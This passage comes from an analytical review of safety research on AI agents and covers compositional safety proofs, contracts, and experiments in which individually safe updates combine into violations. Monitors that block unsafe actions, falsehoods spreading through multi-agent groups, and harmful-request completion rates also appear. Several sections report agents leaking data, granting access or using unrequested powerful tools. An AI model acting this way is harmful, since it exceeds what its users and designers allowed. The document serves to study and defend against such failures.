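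The tool analysed its own description to test whether these principles follow from its design. It recovered all eight with two stronger Claude models, but only three with two weaker OpenAI models. The instructions to the models already contained the principles, which makes the test less independent. However, the same instructions produced none of the eight when the tool analysed the three hardware systems. Without any such instructions, the weaker models found six in one run and averaged 4.7 over three runs.

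The score is also sensitive to wording. A program scored the output by looking for key phrases, and a longer description of the same tool raised the weaker models' score from three to eight. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge these problems and report that an earlier, more favourable result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

Their clearest result, on honesty, came from 20 requests they designed to provoke bad analysis, for example by prompting the model to invent a safety standard. Adding 21 specific rules to the instructions raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is good evidence that specific rules reduce invented standards and overconfident claims, but not that they help the model find more of the real hazards. No safety engineers had scored the same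 analyses for comparison.

Without a known list, engineers could estimate how many hazards are missing by using two independent analyses. If one finds a hazards, the other finds b, and they share m, a standard estimate of the total is

N ≈ ab / m.

If two analyses find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. Together they find 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain. The estimate depends on how analysts decide whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues found that matching items by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured agreement between models by 43 to 61 percentage points. If stricter matching found only 10 hazards in common, the estimated total would rise to 120, with about 60 still missing. The formula also assumes that the analyses miss hazards independently. Two language models with similar training may overlook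 the same ones, which would make the estimate too low.

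## Proofs about combining safe parts

A hazard analysis covers only the combinations someone thinks of, but a proof can cover every combination if engineers can write down how the parts combine. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ attempts such a proof for agents, using a simple model of what each agent can do.

### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera represents each capability, such as reading a calendar or sending an email, as a point. A rule links a set of preconditions to a result and fires only when every precondition is present. The *closure* of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until they add nothing new. Designers choose which capabilities to forbid, and A is safe if its closure contains none of them.

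The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. Running the closure by hand gives

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, because the rule also needs u₁;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, because the rule now fires.

An agent that holds u₁ and an agent that holds u₂ each pass a safety check alone, but the two fail it together. In the calendar agent's leak, u₁ would be reading private events and u₂ would be sending email.

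The forbidden result can also come several steps after the capabilities combine. Spera illustrates closure with a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the user's profile.

| Round | New capabilities | What unlocks them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight search, hotel search, visa check | The request |
| 2 | Price comparison | The profile and both searches |
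| 3 | Flight booking | Price comparison and visa check |
| 3 | Hotel booking | Price comparison |
| 4 | Itinerary | Both bookings |
| 4 | Insurance | Flight booking |
| 4 | Local recommendations | Hotel booking |
| 5 | Package discount | Both bookings and insurance |

The request alone unlocks only the first round, and the profile alone unlocks nothing. Together they lead to all twelve capabilities. If the designers had forbidden flight booking, an analyst who read only the rule for flight booking would not see that combining the two starting capabilities is unsafe, because that rule mentions neither of them.

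This kind of failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule has only one precondition, any capability that two agents reach together traces back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. An agent that started with that capability could have reached the result alone, so checking the agents separately would have been enough.

The more preconditions a rule has, the more ways safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. *Unsafe Only in Combination* gives an example with three preconditions: text from an untrusted source, private data, and a channel to the outside world. An agent with any two of these may be harmless. According to *Safety as Computation* (2026), a rule with k preconditions and a forbidden result creates at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 pairs of safe sets whose union is unsafe. This is the number of ways to divide the preconditions into two non-empty groups,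 so three preconditions give 3 pairs and ten give 511.

### Minimal unsafe sets

A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set that becomes safe if we remove any one of its capabilities, such as {u₁, u₂} in the example above. Every unsafe system contains at least one. An engineer can find one by removing the system's capabilities one at a time and putting back any whose removal makes the system safe. With a complete list of these sets, designers would know exactly which combinations to keep apart.

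Questions about these sets vary a great deal in difficulty.

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is the whole system safe? | One closure run |
| Is this particular set of b capabilities minimal and unsafe? | b + 1 closure runs |
| Is this capability in any minimal unsafe set? | NP-complete: no known method is fast in every case |
| What are all the minimal unsafe sets? | Sometimes exponentially many to list |

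A closure run takes about n + mk steps for n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four preconditions each would take roughly 21,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

Spera claims that the second question is coNP-complete, which would make it about as hard as the third. This contradicts the paper's own definitions, under which an engineer can answer the second question quickly by running the closure once on the full set and once with each capability removed. The claim could be true only if P equalled NP. The third question is the hard one, and *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports that it is NP-complete for if-then rules of this form. The list of minimal unsafe sets can also be very long. If a forbidden outcome needs twenty stages, and either of two tools can complete each stage, there are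 more than a million such sets.

Another of Spera's results fails on the three-capability example. It states that a capability adds less to the closure the more capabilities the system already has. But adding u₂ to an empty system enlarges the closure by one capability, while adding it to a system with u₁ enlarges it by two, u₂ and f. Spera relies on this result to guarantee that choosing new capabilities step by step comes close to the best choice, so that guarantee fails too. The main theorem is unaffected because the example proves it directly.

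### How far the theorem reaches

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new; the contribution is to apply it to AI agents. Logic programmers have studied if-then rules of this kind since the 1970s, and the same behaviour appears in Petri nets, which are diagrams for modelling processes that run in parallel. Security engineers have long known that an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the framework into a database query language and reduces the theorem to one rule with two preconditions.

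That fact rules out inferring "the system is safe" from "each component is safe". Engineers can still check the whole system by pooling all the capabilities, running the closure once, and looking for anything forbidden. Before installing a new tool, they can run the closure again with the tool included.

The result of such a check depends on two assumptions. One is Spera's assumption that capabilities persist, so an agent that once had access to a file always has it. In practice, permissions expire and users revoke them. The assumption can only add to what the system seems able to reach, so it may cause false alarms but won't make the check miss a danger.

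Spera also assumes that the engineers know all the rules. If nobody writes down that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f, the closure check will pass the pair even though it is unsafe. In Tempe, the missing rule would have been that a changed label erases a pedestrian's position history. The theorem doesn't help engineers find such a rule. Finding the rules is harder with language-model agents because they can use tools in ways their designers did not foresee. An agent that can run any code and connect to the internet can recreate many other tools, so a complete list of rules might make almost everything reachable.

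The model also can't represent safeguards directly. As Spera notes in the follow-up, adding capabilities in the model can only make a system less safe. A relief valve or an independent checker makes a real system safer, so engineers have to represent it indirectly, for instance by making the user's approval a precondition for sending email. Even then, closure shows only what a system could do, not how often it would do it, so the result is the same for an agent that leaks data once in ten tasks and one that does so once in ten million.

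### Joint dependencies in ordinary tasks

Spera examined 900 task records, or trajectories, from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents to find out how common rules with several preconditions are. In total, 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) contained at least one joint dependency, a step that needed several earlier results at once. The rate was 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench.

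This suggests that joint dependencies are too common to ignore, but it tells us almost nothing about how dangerous they are. Needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight, for example, is an ordinary joint dependency. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how many of these dependencies lead to something forbidden, how often different components supply the preconditions, and how often agents then cause harm. Spera acknowledges that the figure does not show that any safety incident occurred.

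The count is also uncertain. Spera used a program to infer the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the records and largely agreed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Spera did not measure the program's error rate against an independent standard. Replications on two more benchmarks were pending. The follow-up paper attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, which does not match the first paper's account.

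In 38.2% of the joint cases tested on ToolBench records with realistic delays, a conventional planner started a step before all its preconditions were in place. The first paper calls these "AND-violations". They are planning errors, and the steps started early need not be dangerous, but the follow-up describes them as safe sets that combine to reach something forbidden.

Spera has filed a provisional patent on the methods. This doesn't affect the proof, which readers can quickly check themselves, but it is a reason to want the measurements independently replicated.

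### Assume-guarantee contracts

Component checks are more useful if each one is conditional on how the rest of the system behaves. An *assume-guarantee contract* states the conditions a component's surroundings must meet and what the component guarantees when they do. Engineers had long used such contracts for conventional software when *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applied them to systems containing neural networks.

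*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent relies on a policy service for authorization, so a simple version of the system needs two contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service | The request identifies the right customer | The authorization information, including the refund limit, is valid |
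| Refund agent | The authorization information is valid | Every refund is within the authorized limit |

The service's guarantee is the agent's assumption. If the request identifies the right customer and both components meet their contracts, every refund is within the customer's true limit. Separate teams can check the two components, and a team that changes one without changing its contract only has to recheck that component against the contract.

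Contracts also handle the three-capability example. The contract for the agent that holds u₁ can guarantee that f is out of reach only on the assumption that no other component supplies u₂. The second agent supplies u₂, so an engineer who compares the contracts will find the conflict before connecting the agents. This is consistent with the theorem, because the contract includes the information about the rest of the system that an isolated check leaves out.

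Engineers have to avoid circular assumptions. Suppose the policy service also calculated each limit from the agent's record of past refunds, and its contract assumed that this record was correct. If an error in the record made a limit wrong, and the agent exceeded the limit as a result, neither component would have broken its contract, because each contract applied only if the other component was right. To rule this out, engineers need an additional argument, for example that the first limit was correct and that no later step can introduce an error.

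A contract also helps only if it states the right assumptions. Waymo's software had features to stop its cars from obstructing buses, but these began to cause trouble when a new prediction method reported obstructions differently. A contract that specified what those features assumed about predictions might have prevented this, but engineers often discover such assumptions only when something violates them.

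### When a guarantee can only be statistical

An engineer can sometimes prove that ordinary code meets its contract for every possible input. Such a proof is rarely feasible for a learned model because nobody can fully specify its correct behaviour, so engineers test the model and estimate how often it meets its contract.

In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combined proofs and tests in this way for a simulated automatic emergency brake. Radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system each estimate the distance to the car ahead, and the software uses the median of the three. Manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the combination can be proved safe without any guarantee for the camera, because the median is accurate whatever the camera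 reports. The median is either one of the two accurate readings or the camera's estimate, and it can be the camera's estimate only if that lies between the other two.

The guarantees covered 35% of the simulated scenarios, so Vin and colleagues spent all their testing time on the rest. After eight hours, they could show with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. The improvement assumes that the sensor guarantees hold and that full braking slows the car as specified at least 99% of the time. A carmaker would need evidence for both assumptions, and both lower bounds are far too low for a real car.

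To combine test results, they use a simple rule. If one component meets its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both do so with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If one component is safe with probability 99% and another with probability 98%, both are safe with probability at least 97%, because the chance that either fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, 1% and 2%. This holds however the failures are related, but the bound falls quickly as the system grows. Ten components at 99% each give at least 90%, and a hundred give no guarantee. Multiplying the probabilities would give about 37% for a hundred components, but that assumes failures are independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that this assumption was false for two copies of the same model.

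Engineers can often do better by measuring components in sequence. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the chain rule of probability to three layers of checks on an agent. They check its plan against the user's intent and policies, then whether the current situation is within the operational design domain, and finally the actions themselves. The probability that all three succeed is

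p(plan) × p(situation, given a good plan) × p(action, given both).

The parts don't have to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier parts succeeding. For the refund system, suppose the service gives a valid limit in 99% of requests, and the agent respects the limit in 98% of those. Both succeed in 97.02% of requests. But engineers have to measure the 98% using limits from the real service. If they test the agent on a hand-written set of easy requests, the figure may not apply.

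Estimating these probabilities is harder for agents than for most software. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step depends on what is already in the agent's context, so the steps in one session can't be counted as independent tests. They also note that replacing the language model leaves the contracts intact but requires developers to estimate the probabilities again.

A contract may also need to tolerate brief lapses. In the framework that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, an agent violates the contract if it breaks a hard constraint even once, but it may break a soft constraint if it recovers within k turns. The agent satisfies the contract if it meets each of these conditions with probability at least p over a session. For a refund agent, the spending limit would be a hard constraint, and a rule about polite language could be a soft one. The recovery window resembles Czarnecki and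 Kuwajima's limits on missed detections, but developers have no braking equation to derive k from.

### Putting a number on a failure path

Contracts give a probability that the system behaves as specified, but not the risk that remains when it doesn't. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) try to calculate that risk along a single path through the system. They divide any system into seven layers (physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and timing) and describe a failure as a sequence of steps between layers. For example, in a warehouse robot, corrupted sensor readings lead to corrupted data, then delayed computation, a missed deadline and an unsafe movement.

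Their formula for the remaining risk is

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K.

The terms on top describe how often the threat arises, how exposed and technically feasible the path is, how bad the outcome would be, and how much the damage spreads. K measures how well the controls work:

K = (probability of catastrophe without the controls) / (probability of catastrophe with them).

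K is 2 if the controls halve the probability and 1 if they have no effect. Karim and colleagues calculate the probabilities with a Markov model, in which the system moves randomly between states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, at rates the analyst supplies. The system cannot leave the catastrophic state.

For the warehouse robot, they report K = 1.527 and a 0.506 probability of catastrophe with the controls, so the probability without them would be 1.527 × 0.506, or about 0.77. The controls reduce the probability by roughly a third, but a catastrophe is still slightly more likely than not. These probabilities are for the first 0.75 seconds after the failure path has started, not for the robot's use in general. For a banking agent that processes loan documents, K = 1.339 and the probability is 0.223 with the controls, so it would be about 0.30 without them.

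The final scores are 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for the banking agent. They come from default parameter values and have no unit of money or injury, so Karim and colleagues say that readers should interpret them "comparatively, not as absolute loss estimates". The researchers also ran 5,000 simulations of each system, which gave an average of 2,553,038 for the robot. The close agreement shows that the calculations are consistent, but it cannot validate the parameters because the simulations use the same model.

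Even comparisons between systems are doubtful, because K is a ratio. Reducing the probability of catastrophe from 77% to 51% gives almost the same K as reducing it from 0.077% to 0.051%, although the second system is a thousand times safer. The formula's other terms would have to account for this difference, and it is unclear whether reachability and exploitability do. The robot's score is about 2.7 times the banking agent's, but it would be almost 7 times as high if each score were multiplied by the probability of catastrophe without controls. Comparing two sets of controls on the same path is more reliable, because everything except K stays the same.

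Karim and colleagues also present a "composition theorem", but it shows only that the formula gives a well-defined risk if analysts can describe a valid path and supply a value for every term. It does not show how to add up the risks of several paths, and Karim and colleagues leave overlapping controls in multi-agent systems to future work.

This is a serious limitation for interaction failures. Each step on a path leads from one layer to the next, like a rule with a single precondition. In Spera's smallest example, f needs u₁ and u₂ together, so neither chain alone leads to it. An analyst could follow the path from u₁ and use the exploitability term to account for the chance that u₂ is present, but would first have to know that the combination was dangerous.

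## Experiments that combine individually safe parts

Experimenters can find unsuspected dangerous combinations by running the parts separately and then together. Spera's theorem proves that safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, but it does not show whether this happens to agents doing ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues found that it did when they ran their four-configuration test on agents that update their own scaffolds.

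### Pairs and triples of updates

The agent's language model was always Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Four kinds of component in the agent's scaffold could change: memory, prompts, skills (reusable procedures) and tools. Published methods for learning from experience generated the updates to each kind. Nobody designed an update to cause harm, and no attacker took part.

For each request, Zhang and colleagues took two updates to different kinds of component and ran the system with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept the request, the model and the rest of the scaffold the same. They fixed the list of pairs before looking at the joint results, so they could not favour pairs that failed.

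A pair of updates was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its task. If an update is unsafe by itself, a later violation doesn't show that the combination caused it. An update that stops the agent from working may be safe only because the agent does so little. The researchers examined the tool calls and their effects to confirm that a violation came from the combination.

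They used three benchmarks that provide simulated tools and explicit safety criteria:

- *AgentDojo*: 60 variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund.
- *Agent-SafetyBench*: 13 tasks with a variety of tools.
- *Agent Security Bench*: 47 ordinary tasks for ten agents, in fields such as finance, medicine and system administration. The tool update gave each agent a powerful capability that its tasks did not call for, such as shutting down a system.

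They also tested triples of updates, which were eligible only if every smaller configuration was acceptable. Each pair or triple in the table is a set of updates tried on one request.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Failures | Eligible triples | Three-way failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | Too few to analyse |
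| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A developer who had tested every pair would have missed all 18 three-way failures. But testing single updates is still worthwhile. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 pairs were ineligible because the original agent was already unsafe, or because one update alone made it unsafe or spoiled the task.

### Why the rates differ

The 14% on AgentDojo comes from a narrow set of cases. The researchers had one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update, and every pair included the tool update. The 22 failures therefore involve at most ten distinct pairs, all on variants of the same request. A prompt update that conflicts with the tool update may do so on many of the 60 variants, and each conflict counts as a separate failure.

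Agent Security Bench covers far more varied work. Zhang and colleagues also screened its updates in advance. They accepted a package if each update alone let the agent finish a task without using the new capability, and 174 of 235 packages passed. They then tried each package on other tasks for the same agent. The screening helps explain why 91% of pairs were eligible. In many of these pairs, the updates probably had little to do with the new task, which would lower the failure rate.

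On Agent-SafetyBench, 2 failures in 11 pairs give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 2% to 52%, even if we treat the pairs as independent. The result shows that interaction failures can occur on this benchmark, but it provides almost no information about how common they are.

Chance could also explain some of the failures, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose every run had a 1.5% chance of a violation, regardless of the updates. Then about 1.5% of the pairs that passed the first three runs would fail the fourth, which is the rate observed on Agent Security Bench. The researchers' inspection of the failing runs makes this explanation less likely, but they do not report repeating the configurations, which would have tested it more directly.

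The design still gives good evidence for the main finding that interaction failures exist and that combining the parts caused them. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system.

### How many combinations are there?

Suppose a scaffold has n versions or entries, which the researchers call states, of each of three component types: memory, prompts and skills together, and tools. A combination takes at most one state from each type and involves at least two types. There are three ways to choose two types, each with n² combinations, and n³ ways to take one state from all three types. The total is

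3n² + n³.

With ten states of each type, there are 3 × 100 pairs and 1,000 triples, for a total of 1,300 combinations. Adding one memory entry creates another 120, because the entry can combine with any of the 20 states of the other two types, or with any of the 100 pairs that take one state from each. With a hundred states of each type, the total is 1,030,000, and one new entry adds 10,200.

Testing takes more runs than there are combinations, because each combination has to be tried on several actual requests. Trying 1,300 combinations on 60 requests each would take 78,000 runs. The count also leaves out combinations of parts of the same type, such as two memory entries, which other researchers have found can be harmful together.

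Even a complete set of tests on today's requests could miss a dangerous combination, because two updates may be in the same scaffold for months before a request triggers both. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking combinations while the agent is working.

### Checking combinations as they occur

Their monitor keeps a *hypergraph*, a network whose links can join more than two points. Each point is a component state, and each link joins states that might affect the same action. When the scaffold changes, the software uses the part of the network near the change to propose new links. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones, so the software never has to list every combination.

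The monitor records which states are in use for the current decision. Once all the states in a link are in use, it checks the agent's next action and blocks it if unsafe. In the bank account example, Bob's membership of the authorised group and the stored account would form a link. The monitor would check an action that used both, but could skip one that used only Bob's membership.

| Benchmark | Failures without the monitor | Failures with it | Share of actions checked |
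|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 2 (1.3%) | 33.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 | 20.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 (0.1%) | 24.6% |

The monitor prevented 40 of the 43 failures and added about 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action prevented 42, but added 81 to 140 seconds. Two existing methods that test a scaffold when it changes left 12 and 14 failures. This result fits the argument that some combinations stay dormant during testing.

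However, the monitor had an important advantage because its safety checker applied each benchmark's own criterion for a violation. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor usually checks at the right moments, provided its checker has the right criterion. A company's checker would have to recognise harm without being given that criterion. If a dangerous combination is missing from the network, the monitor may not check the action at all.

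The effect on usefulness is also unclear. The eligibility rule required that each update alone preserve the agent's ability to do its task. With both updates and the monitor, the agent succeeded on only 59%, 55% and 63% of eligible pairs on the three benchmarks. Checking every action gave similar or lower success rates. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for both updates without a monitor, so we cannot tell whether the combination or the monitoring caused most of the loss.

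### Changing the order of the agents

The pattern of connections between agents, called the *interaction topology*, can also cause problems, even if the agents stay the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on simulated loan decisions in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They generated 5,760 applications, one for each combination of credit score, income, loan size, age, visa status and a name that suggested the applicant's ethnicity.

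Four agents assessed each application, one each as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. All four used the same language model, with different instructions. In the sequential version, each agent read the earlier agents' assessments, and the last one made the decision. The researchers changed only the order of the agents. The table gives the share of applications that each model approved under the strictest and most lenient orders.

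| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives narrower ranges, 67% to 95% for the small model and 14 points for the larger ones, and mentions a fourth model but the paper reports no results for it. These discrepancies make the exact figures doubtful, but even 14 points would matter to a lender.

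Bajaj and colleagues also found that, with the small model, agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With the 70B-class models, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. The researchers interpret this as a cascade, in which later agents follow the first one instead of judging for themselves.

The larger models' approval rates varied by 14 to 22 points depending on the order of the agents, so some agents must have changed their decisions after reading earlier ones. High agreement alone would not prove this, since four good assessors might independently reach the same answer, but in that case their order would make no difference.

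In the parallel version, the four agents worked independently and a fifth model acted as judge. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved 98.3% of applications. It accepted 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all of the others. Bajaj and colleagues call this *functional collapse*. The approval rates of different demographic groups were nearly equal, but only because the system had almost stopped assessing risk. Llama 70B did not collapse, and its approval rate rose from 75% for low credit scores to 90% for high ones.

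### How a false statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false statement through groups of three or four agents, whereas the loan experiment measured decisions about thousands of cases. They used six popular software frameworks for building such groups. Two of the frameworks arrange the agents in a chain, two have a central agent direct the others (a *star*), and two let every agent see the whole conversation (a *mesh*).

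The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. By the end, the notice had reached every agent in five frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

In the two star frameworks, a falsehood that began with the central agent reached all the agents. One that began with a worker reached 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because other workers received it only if the central agent passed it on.

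To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrow a model from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently accepts the falsehood. In each round, an agent that accepts it drops it with probability δ, and each neighbour that accepts it has a chance β of passing it on. The next value of sᵢ is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product runs over the agents j whose output agent i reads. If β is 0.42 and two such agents both accept the falsehood, the chance that at least one of them passes it on is 1 − 0.58², or about 66%.

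The paper also derives a short test, which predicts that a small error will grow if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius, a number calculated from the network of connections. For a central agent with three workers, ρ is √3, or about 1.73. Fitting the model to LangGraph runs gave β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08, so βρ is about 0.73 and the test predicts growth.

The test fails for a one-way chain, however. No output returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the test predicts no growth for any β. Yet the notice reached 89% and 100% of the agents in the two chain frameworks. The full equation can describe this spread because each agent can still infect the next. A low βρ is therefore not evidence that a chain is safe.

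The near-total spread also depends on the notice being part of an agent's instructions, which agents should normally follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely corrupted the final output, although it did so in 46.7% of runs for one combination of framework and task.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. A correction in round 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 in round 4 and 3.9 in round 6. But this measure rises almost automatically the later the correction comes. It shows how much work a correction has to undo, not whether the agents would accept it.

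Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar contrast between errors that all agents see and errors that only one sees. They ran three Qwen models in six arrangements on questions that require information from several documents. A factual error in the agents' shared input reduced average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving the error to one agent reduced average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

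The first case is a common-cause failure, because all the agents start from the same wrong information. The largest model had the highest accuracy when there were no errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. This suggests that, at least on tasks like these, protecting shared instructions and documents deserves more attention than guarding against the occasional mistake by a single agent.

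### Does topology matter more than the models?

Bajaj and colleagues claim in the full title of their paper that safety and fairness depend on topology, "Not on Model Scale or Alignment". They also write that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale.

Their own results contradict this. Moving from the 3B to the 70B Llama model reduced the range of approval rates from 59 points to about 22, and the functional collapse disappeared. Only the increase in agreement supports their view that larger models make things worse. They also never compared models that differed only in the strength of their safety training, so the experiment cannot show that alignment is unimportant.

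*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. The researchers gave harmful requests to six models in up to 13 arrangements of agents. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the requests in any arrangement, while Qwen3-VL, which has weaker safety training, completed between 20% and 37% depending on the arrangement.

No topology was safest in every setting. With GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest on browser tasks and the chain on coding tasks. Even models with strong safety training sometimes became more vulnerable on desktop tasks when one agent delegated work to another.

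*ORBIT* (2026) concludes that safety training is the strongest predictor of baseline safety. Among single agents on the browser benchmark, the rate of successful misuse ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for a Llama 70B model. Changing only the topology raised the rate for a Qwen model from 17% to 36%. *ORBIT* reuses some of the data from Hagag and colleagues, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

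In one test, reliability also depended on both the model and the network's topology. The test, *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026), required 25 agents to pass coded messages through a network to whichever agent could decode them. With structured messages, GLM-5.2 succeeded at least 91% of the time in all four topologies, and gpt-oss-20b never exceeded 4%. Topology made the most difference for Qwen3.6-27B, the model of intermediate ability, which succeeded 36% of the time in a chain and 100% in a star.

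*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations on ordinary tasks. More capable models performed better on average, but the best arrangement depended on the task. Using several agents instead of one improved performance by 81% on one kind of financial analysis but reduced it by 70% on a planning task. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent checked their work.

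Systems with the same topology can still differ in how vulnerable they are to false claims. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star, but when Xie and colleagues tried more persuasive false claims, these corrupted about 42% of the final outputs in CrewAI and nearly all of them in LangGraph. The two frameworks route and reuse messages differently.

The evidence therefore supports testing models together in the arrangement that a developer plans to release. It does not establish that the arrangement matters more than the choice of models, so a developer who changes either has good reason to repeat the tests.

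### Deployed agents and stronger models

None of these experiments estimates how often deployed agents fail. Zhang and colleagues put both updates into use and then measured how often a violation followed. For a real system, we would also need to know how often the two updates exist together and how often a request uses both. If one request in 1,000 used a dangerous pair, and the agent then broke a rule half the time, there would be one violation in 2,000 requests. The developer would need usage records to estimate how often requests use a dangerous pair.

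The results may also change with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen3-32B, and Xie and colleagues do not identify the model behind their agents. None of the studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026. GPT-5.4's low misuse rates are encouraging, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still fail to notice that two harmless updates conflict.

A stronger model might not always do better. An agent that uses a powerful tool its task does not call for shows poor judgment, and better training would probably help. But in the bank account example, the agent gives Bob access because its rule permits it. A model that follows rules more reliably might cause this failure more often, unless it also recognises that the designers never intended the result.

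## Experiments on whether models catch one another's errors

In the multi-agent experiments, errors often passed through several agents uncorrected. Developers still add a second model to check the first, because if the second catches most of what the first misses, neither has to be very reliable alone. The second model helps less when both tend to miss the same errors.

### Splitting a safety requirement between two elements

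The safety level that ISO 26262 gives a requirement sets how rigorously engineers must develop whatever fulfils it. The standard lets them split a strict requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, and the two must be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both keep the original level, according to Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*. (ASIL is the standard's name for the safety level, and DFA is dependent failure analysis, the search for failures that could affect both elements.)

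ISO covers splitting and dependent failures in the same part of the standard, which excludes nominal performance. This exclusion is a problem for learned models. A camera and a lidar with separate wiring and processors might share no malfunction, yet both could fail to detect a pedestrian in heavy snow even when nothing is broken. Sari and Reuss therefore discuss extending the analysis to shortcomings in the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

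### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or one error in 400. If their misses coincide completely, both miss 5%, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers the cases in between. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

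p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the misses.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 3× |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 7× |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 12× |
| 1 | 5% | 20× |

A small correlation between checkers' misses matters more when the checkers are more accurate. If two checkers each miss one error in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error about once in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about one in 10,000.

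Two checkers' errors can be correlated even if the checkers have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each checker misses 1% of easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of hard ones. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 1.7% of all cases get past both checkers, almost seven times the 0.25% that multiplying the overall rates would give.

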